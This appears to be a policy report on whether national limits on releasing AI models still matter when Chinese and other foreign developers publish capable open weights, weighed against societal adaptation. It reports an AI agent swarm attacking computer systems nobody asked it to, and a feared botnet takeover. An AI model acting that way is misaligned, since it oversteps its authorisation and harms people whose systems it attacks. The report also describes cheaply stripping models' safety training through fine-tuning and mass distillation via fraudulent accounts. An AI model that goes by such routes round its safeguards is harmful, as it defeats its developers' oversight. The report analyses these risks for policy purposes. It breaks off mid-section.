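# National AI release limits when capable open-weight models come from abroad, and the case for falling back on adaptation

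## Release limits, open weights and adaptation

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as files that anyone can download. A government can restrict how companies under its jurisdiction release models, for instance by blocking the release of one that can write working cyberattacks. It has no such authority over companies abroad, and by the end of 2026 several developers outside the United States, most of them Chinese, were publishing models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Policy analysts therefore disagree about whether national limits still achieve anything, or whether governments should focus on preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway.

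### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights, which contain almost everything that money paid for, costs next to nothing.

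Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service, either through an app or from other software through an application programming interface (API), and never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which someone would need to reproduce the model or examine how it was made. Most of the releases in this dispute are open-weight only. The largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), so many people will use them through a hosting company that has downloaded a copy.

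A developer that hosts its own model can filter prompts and answers, monitor use for patterns of abuse, close the accounts of customers who break its terms, fix a flaw for every user at once and, as a last resort, switch the model off. These controls are imperfect, because users find prompts that get past the filters and a customer who loses one account can open another. But the developer can still act on what it learns after release.

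A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. It cannot recall them, because copies sit on machines that it does not control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. It can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot see how people use the model on those machines. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. They can train it further on harmful examples (fine-tuning) so that it stops refusing requests, or delete the code that blocks certain requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Z.ai at a few thousand dollars of computing.

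Some weaker controls remain after release. Sites that host model files can take down a dangerous model, which stops casual users but not a determined person who finds another copy. Licence terms still apply, but they are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, and the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence of how little such terms can enforce. Work done before release is more effective. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

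On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API only and promised the full weights by 4 November, as Willison noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The weights were out by late November, when China's state-run People's Daily published *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Once Moonshot had uploaded the weights, it could no longer reverse its decision to release them. The hold time is how long a developer waits between reaching a capability and publishing weights that have it. In this case, the public part of the hold time lasted days or weeks.

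People want open weights for much the same reasons that make them hard to govern. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its data there. Speakers of a small language can adapt the model without asking permission, and outside researchers can examine its internals for flaws.

### Three kinds of national restriction

In this report, a release limit is a rule or decision by which a country delays, narrows or forbids access to a model made by its own developers. It can restrict publication or foreign customers' access. Public debate often groups both with bans on using foreign models at home, which are not release limits. The three measures have very different effects on diffusion, the spread of a given capability to more people and organisations.

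If a country stops its developers from publishing a model's weights, others can get them only through theft or a leak. But the limit binds only that country's developers, so it delays diffusion only until someone elsewhere publishes a model with the same ability. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found few binding rules of this sort. The European Union had a voluntary code that recommended safety measures before the release of both open and closed models, the United States had no enforceable framework, and China's rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Webster points out that China's government can still stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but it allowed them to release DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, a Chinese limit would probably slow diffusion more than an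 American one.

A country can also bar foreigners from using closed models that its own companies host. This denies them a capability until an open-weight model offers it. It may also slow foreign developers that use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can pass on part of its ability. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting American models' outputs in this way. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, a limit on foreign access could lengthen the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Developers could still get around the limit, since those investigated reportedly used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The limit also gives foreign customers a reason to switch to open weights, which no foreign government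 can withdraw from them.

Restricting domestic use of foreign models is a different policy from limiting domestic releases. In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described renewed interest in such a ban in Washington, but noted that downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that there was still no blanket ban by mid-October, and instead described technical defences against distillation and bans on government procurement.

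Even a ban that worked would do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because criminals at home would ignore it and it wouldn't apply to anyone abroad. The case for a ban rests on other concerns, chiefly economic dependence on China and hidden flaws in models that sit deep inside company networks. These concerns are real, and they are the basis for the House committees' comparison with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing.

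The US can also blacklist a foreign developer by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American firms then need a licence to supply the developer, which limits what it can buy. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Z.ai was already on the list and continued to publish weights.

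### Adaptation

The alternative to restricting a capability is to make its spread less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while holding fixed the capability and how far it has spread. The definition rests on a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, and it spreads to users. One of them uses it in a way that could do harm. That use leads to an initial harm, such as a break-in to a company's computers, which then leads to further damage.

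Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying", because they change which capabilities exist and who has them. These measures include release limits and a developer's own decisions to offer a model only through an API or to cut off customers who misuse it. Adaptive measures take the capability and its spread as given and intervene later to avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage.

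The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick particular employees into giving up access to sensitive files. A company can reduce the harm without any change to the model. It can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and defend against the emails that still arrive by training staff to recognise them. As a remedy for a successful break-in, the paper suggests keeping some false and misleading documents on the company's servers, so that the stolen files are less useful to whoever buys them.

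Avoidance means making a harmful act harder or less attractive for someone who already has the model. It is the least intuitive of these categories because the name suggests keeping the capability away from people. Credible punishment is one form of avoidance, and controlling something else the act requires is another. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders, so that a would-be maker of a biological weapon lacks the material even if a model has explained every step.

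Bernardi and colleagues compare capability-modifying measures to cutting emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Few people in climate policy think that preparation makes emission cuts pointless, and the paper presents adaptation as a complement to capability-modifying measures. The claim that only adaptation remains uses the paper's term but goes further than its framework.

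Measures that modify diffusion and measures that help society adapt are also hard to separate in practice. Under staged access, a developer gives a model first to selected users, such as maintainers of critical software, and to the public later or never. Withholding the model from everyone else modifies diffusion. The repairs that the selected users make in the meantime are adaptation, and they depend on the model being withheld. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason, to give society more time.

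### Who publishes capable weights, and why

Four Chinese developers of open-weight models stand out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest open-weight model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and publishes the GLM series, including GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the technology and cloud-computing group, publishes the Qwen family and announced in July 2026 that it would release the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, as reported in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models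 openly, so the supply would not end if one firm stopped.

The strongest publishers of open-weight models outside China are Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and the French company Mistral, which publishes Mistral Large 4. Amazon (2026) compared several open-weight models on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks, Ergo 74.2%, GLM 5.3 69.5% and Mistral Large 4 59.1%. The comparison did not include DeepSeek or Qwen. Two days later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo 177 days behind. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but keep their most capable systems closed.

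A shortage of computing power gives Chinese firms a further reason to publish their weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company draw on the hardware of every other firm that hosts the model. Chan thinks the controls make the practice more attractive but do not fully explain it.

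Because the weights are free to download, the companies that release them have to make money in other ways. Alibaba hopes that developers who build on Qwen will rent its cloud services, and Moonshot still sells API access. Releasing weights also builds a young company's reputation, which helps it attract investors and staff. Once some firms release their weights, rivals feel pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models before the company released its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025. It is uncertain whether any of this will be profitable in the long run, and some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

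The state's role in this is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight distribution as a Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on China, backed by state funds and subsidised computing. Meinhardt and colleagues agree that official support has mattered, and trace it to a 2017 national plan. But they find that this support has mostly taken the form of a favourable environment rather than direct subsidy, and that DeepSeek rose with little or no state help. Commercial motives seem enough to explain why firms began to publish. Official approval helps to explain why they have been free to continue, but that approval has conditions. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for openness in AI and also for security and controllability, which Webster reads as a balance that Beijing has not yet settled. The House committees mention reports that Beijing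 has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

If developers abroad are likely to publish a comparable model within months, can a national release limit still prevent enough harm, by gaining time and influencing those developers, to outweigh its drawbacks? Or is the spread of these models now so far beyond any one government's control that adaptation at home is the only useful policy left?

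## The case that national limits fail and only adaptation remains

Many critics of release limits start from the fact that a government can give orders only to its own developers, though few spell out every step from there. Stated as strongly as possible, their argument runs:

1. Soon after a domestic developer reaches a dangerous capability, at least one foreign developer will reach it too.
2. At least one of those foreign developers will publish weights that have it.
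3. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards cheaply.
4. A national release limit binds only domestic developers.
5. So a national limit does not prevent the capability from spreading.
6. So all the country can still do is adapt, by reducing the harm that the capability does once it has spread.

Nothing here requires foreign developers to be hostile, ahead or numerous. One willing publisher is enough.

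Bernardi and colleagues explain why the number of developers will keep growing. They cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. As costs fall, a rule that covers every model above a set level of ability has to apply to smaller and smaller developers, someday perhaps to individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think policing them all would be impractical and undesirable. They also expect some governments to stay permissive whatever others require. Some developers also leave safeguards out on purpose, as Mistral did with certain weights so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

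*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. The model was closed, and the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the more basic weakness. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI can screen what customers submit for fine-tuning or stop offering the service, while Moonshot can do neither for a copy of Kimi on someone else's server.

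The premise most open to doubt is that a foreign developer will publish a capable model's weights. That depends on the commercial interests of a few firms and on whether the Chinese government allows it, and either could change.

### The earliest release decides

A small model makes the argument more exact. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Take a fixed capability, such as writing a working exploit. Developer *i* reaches it on date *r*ᵢ and publishes the weights after a hold time *h*ᵢ. The capability becomes openly available on date *T*, the earliest of these publication dates:

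*T* = the minimum, over all developers *i*, of (*r*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ)

A developer that never publishes has an infinite hold time, so it drops out of the calculation. Under the argument's assumptions, a national limit raises the hold time *h*ᵢ for domestic developers and changes no other term.

Suppose that without the limit, the first domestic developer would publish on date *D*, and that the first foreign developer publishes on date *F*. If *F* is earlier than *D*, the limit changes nothing. If *D* is earlier, a limit that holds domestic developers back by a period *L* delays open availability by *L*, up to a maximum of *F* − *D*, the lead that domestic developers have over foreign ones.

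Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 are an example. He scores models on one index built from many benchmarks, and that score can stand in for a capability here.

| Open-weight model | Score | Weights public | Days behind the closed frontier on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 4 November | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | 1 December | 177 |

When Amazon published Ergo, a better downloadable model had already been available for 27 days. If the American government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, a downloadable model scoring at least 323 would still have become available on the same date.

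The result depends on which developer the limit applies to. If Beijing had stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have delayed open-weight models at the 337 level for 29 days by 3 December, since no other open-weight model had reached that level by then. Anthropic, an American company, keeps its models closed. If it had wanted to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5, which reached Ergo's level on 9 June, a rule against it would have delayed open-weight models at that level by up to 148 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

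So the example supports only the narrower claim that restricting a developer is pointless when it trails an open foreign rival. Restricting the leading developer can still matter a good deal. Anthropic already chooses to withhold its weights, so an American rule against publishing them would add time only if the company changed its mind.

A weakness of this example is that an index averages many skills. Two models with the same score can differ in the one skill that worries a government, and models with that skill could have been released in the opposite order from the one in the table.

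### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will publish its model's weights, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group whose members can each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for all, but can only estimate imperfectly whether the action would do good. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

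Suppose the action is harmful and each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that at least one of them acts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action's true value is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then errs about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

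A national limit removes some agents from the group. On the same assumptions, a country that restrains one developer out of ten lowers the probability from 82% to 79%. Bostrom and colleagues considered a norm of deferring to the law, and noted that where only national laws exist, it would recreate the curse between nations, because the country most optimistic about the action would be the most likely to allow it.

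The model of well-meaning agents fits AI only loosely. Developers publish weights largely for commercial reasons, which makes publication likelier than the model implies. But their decisions are not independent, which could make publication less likely. Most of the strongest open-weight developers answer to one government, which could restrain all of them at once. Counting jurisdictions rather than firms may be more realistic, and with three agents the probability in the example is only 40%. Very few parties can keep a secret for a long time. Bostrom and colleagues note that the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have had it. The staff of an American magazine then worked it out and published it.

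Their remedy for the curse is coordination. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The curse is therefore a good reason to doubt that one country can contain a capability alone, but it doesn't show that several countries together would fail.

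### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-developed case for relying on society's defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "nonproliferation" for any policy that tries to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, so the two positions are closely related.

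Part of the case against nonproliferation is that governments could not enforce it without unprecedented international coordination. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich companies can afford to train them, and criminals would ignore a licensing rule.

The more distinctive claim is that trying to enforce a release limit would make society less safe. If a handful of companies supply every model, a flaw in one model exposes everyone who has built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access that safety research needs. And a country that had relied on restricting a capability would be badly prepared when somebody leaked the weights. If this is right, a release limit could do more harm than good even when it slows the spread of capabilities.

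In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers over releases. They write that nuclear nonproliferation was costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available AI trails the frontier by a few months at most. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights and then perhaps access to hosted models, and it would have to do more with each new generation. Kapoor and Narayanan want those who propose such powers to specify where the restrictions would stop.

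Encryption is their main precedent. In the 1990s the American government imposed export controls on encryption software and proposed that products include a back door for the state. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with source code for RSA, a widely used encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

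The encryption precedent is good evidence that a government struggles to control software once people can copy it. It is weaker evidence about who will produce the next AI model, because any competent programmer can write code that fits on a T-shirt, whereas few organisations can train a leading model. Encryption is also mainly a protective technology, so its history is little help in judging the value of delaying a mainly offensive one by several months.

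Much depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and the two authors have shifted somewhat on this question. In 2025 they said that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. In their 2026 essay they acknowledge that AI might change that balance. They expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also say that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

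Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan launched a research organisation around these ideas in November with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. But they want it at the centre of a broad portfolio of defences, and they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. The best-known advocates of resilience therefore claim that adaptation should come first, not that it is all that remains.

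### Where the users go

Other critics argue that limits backfire by sending users to suppliers the limiting country cannot influence. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see the episode as a lesson to foreign governments and firms that depending on American AI is a risk.

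They support this with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that users have alternatives to American models, but they don't show that American limits caused the shift, which started long before June 2026 and could also reflect the Chinese models' much lower prices.

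Limits on publishing weights raise the same worry. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train their own leading model, so they will build on whichever open ones exist. Stopping American companies from publishing would therefore not affect Chinese progress, but it would push these users towards Chinese models.

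Losing customers to China is chiefly a commercial and diplomatic problem, and a hospital that switches models does not become more dangerous. Gomes extends the objection to security, arguing that when people lose access to a monitored service, some will run a model on their own machines, where no provider can notice misuse. As indirect evidence, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey shows how people get around workplace bans, but it is weak evidence about whether criminals would otherwise have stayed on a monitored service.

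A capability may also have spread before anyone restricts it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results within weeks by running several older open-weight models in parallel. In the earliest-release model, *T* had already passed for at least part of what Mythos could do. However, the firms searched the same code in which Mythos had found its flaws, and knowing where to look may have made their task easier.

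### From "does not prevent" to "only adaptation remains"

Even if all the premises hold and a national limit cannot prevent diffusion, the conclusion that only adaptation remains requires two further assumptions. The first is that delay has no benefits, or at least that its drawbacks outweigh them. The second is that nothing the country does affects when foreign developers reach the capability or how long they hold it.

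Several writers accept most of the premises but draw other conclusions. Gomes proposes safeguards built into the chips that train and run models, under international supervision. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose denying foreigners access to American models but favour regulation at home, and note that China already requires a security assessment before a public launch. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible, which is adaptation, but he also wants AI companies to guard access to their hosted models much more closely.

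The same gap has appeared in American policy. In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced systems, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still face requirements to reduce risk. For example, requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data could make an American open-weight model safer without keeping it off the market, but it would do nothing about a Chinese model.

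The numbered argument also concerns a fixed capability, but by the time that capability is freely available, closed models will have newer ones. Bernardi and colleagues think that limits defined relative to the best current models may stay feasible after limits at a fixed level have become unworkable, because only a few developers are near the frontier at any moment. Such a policy would keep each new capability out of general circulation for a while, but none permanently.

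Whether delay is worthwhile depends on what people can accomplish in the meantime. Those who defend limits as a way to buy time want the delay because it allows for adaptation. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and a government could use it to repair vulnerable software. Some sceptics agree that delay can be useful. Stout, who thinks American export controls have failed, says that at best they buy time and that their value depends on how the country uses it.

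The argument treats *h*ᵢ abroad as fixed, but one reply is that American limits influence foreign developers and governments, and so can change their hold times. If Beijing copied an American rule, Moonshot's hold time would lengthen and *T* would change, even though the American rule had no force in China. A limit could also shorten hold times abroad by making it more attractive for rivals to publish quickly. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order suggests this, though the company may have already planned the date.

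Those who want to combine release limits with controls on chips argue that the foreign arrival dates, *r*ᵢ, can be delayed, because a developer with less computing power should reach a given capability later. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Distillation could also change the arrival dates. According to Stout, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Anthropic had separately reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout treats this as a failure to secure access to hosted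 models, and as a reason to stop trying to control open ones. But if the allegation is true, Moonshot's progress depended partly on American models and chips, which counts against the assumption that American choices don't affect foreign timetables. Anthropic's figures don't measure how many months the laboratories saved.

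## The case that limits are still worth having

People who defend limits on powerful AI disagree about what the limits are for. Some want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. Others want a few more months to prepare, or a stronger negotiating position with China. A foreign developer that publishes its weights threatens some of these aims much more than others.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

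The most ambitious proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that supplies training data. They want states to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They call this nonproliferation and propose three measures, drawing on the control of weapons of mass destruction.

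Under compute security, states would treat advanced chips much as they treat fissile material. They would monitor shipments and track inventories, and the chips could report their location, which would make smuggling harder. Information security means guarding the weights of the most advanced models against theft. AI security covers technical safeguards that detect and block malicious use, similar to the screening of DNA orders.

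Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate plan of deterrence for great powers, in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Their nonproliferation measures treat China as a potential partner, because every state has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. This shared interest is their best reply to the argument that national limits are futile. If Beijing fears an AI-assisted pandemic as much as Washington does, it has its own reason to stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing a model that could help cause one.

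Without that cooperation, the plan has a large gap, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, and users can strip out the safeguards. Chip controls would still make a very large model harder to run, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The plan therefore needs every country with a capable developer to keep dangerous weights private. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open weights increase the danger. They also call coordinating nonproliferation among countries a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one with no clear test of success.

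### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she thinks a serious effort to indefinitely prevent these capabilities from spreading would fail and damage people's freedom.

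Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner points to falling costs. The best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train, but any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper to match. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any moment, which only a few organisations can afford to build. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Preventing misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability target, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears.

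Suppose the first model with such an ability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years, training one costs $100,000, and a regulator that once had to watch a handful of companies has to watch thousands. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first governments could guard the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to inspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that in AI, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

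Toner criticises the many supporters of open models who stop at this point, because the danger remains even if nonproliferation can't remove it. She proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. The length of the buffer is *T* − *A*, where *A* is the date the danger becomes clear and *T*, as before, is the date of open availability.

A country can lengthen the buffer by making *T* later. To do this, Toner supports limited, targeted nonproliferation, and she values keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The country can also make *A* earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities better. Her example is the uplift trial, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. When she wrote, OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in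 creating known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Better forecasting adds time to the buffer that foreign developers can't cancel, whereas they can cancel what a national limit adds because *T* depends on whoever publishes first. If evaluators detect a capability in January that they would otherwise have noticed in April, defenders gain three months even if Moonshot's release date doesn't change. Defenders lose time when a developer withholds a model and also hides what it can do, because outsiders don't know what to prepare for.

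Toner wants governments to use the buffer for large defensive projects, such as helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and expanding systems that detect disease outbreaks. Some people have told her that frontier models will take care of defense by countering weaker models. She thinks this can partly work in some cases, but treats it as one part of the preparation.

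Toner makes two exceptions. The first is very fast AI progress, which could bring several new threats within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil. The buffers might then be too short for anyone to adapt. Toner says she doesn't much like humanity's chances in that case, although she still prefers making the most of the buffers to clamping down on access. The second is AI takeover, in which people lose control of AI systems. Societies have long adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help.

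Toner's case against nonproliferation doesn't apply to controls aimed at the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they could reduce the number of organisations able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She also suspects that the dispute is partly about terminology. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, mainly because they worry about takeover and expect very fast progress.

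### Amodei on slowing the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down because of such frontier risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that this development could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

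Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He calls this "pacing" and says it doesn't mean halting training.

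Pacing acts on development rather than release, but it also affects diffusion. If a developer reaches a capability later, it cannot publish a model with that capability, and rivals cannot distil the capability from its models, until then.

Amodei grants that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used that time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

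Concern about China limits how much Amodei is willing to slow AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing by more could let those projects pull ahead. He expects the Chinese projects to run the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if they escaped those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

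A longer lead would therefore leave more room to slow down, and Amodei wants chip policy to provide that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary critical of the plan, reports that he thinks any international agreement must be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. Amodei kept to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants coordination with China on safety while the United States maintains its export controls, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

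Amodei wants a year or two of slowing, but his own rule would allow only about three months if the American lead were as short as the 93 days that Raschka measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier. Raschka compared public models, so the lead in unreleased ones may be longer, and tighter chip controls might extend it.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the same point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly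 as possible without losing to China.

Bauschard criticizes the rule from the opposite direction. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A country that leads on a benchmark still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones. He says the lead matters only if it creates a specific gap in capability that the other side can't counter. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat more than Amodei's rule allows without a disaster. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it would soon lose its chance to act, and tempt it to act before then.

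### Delay, influence and leverage

Defenders of limits often treat three claims as one: that a limit delays the spread of capable models, that it changes what foreign developers and governments do, and that it preserves bargaining power through control of computing resources. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

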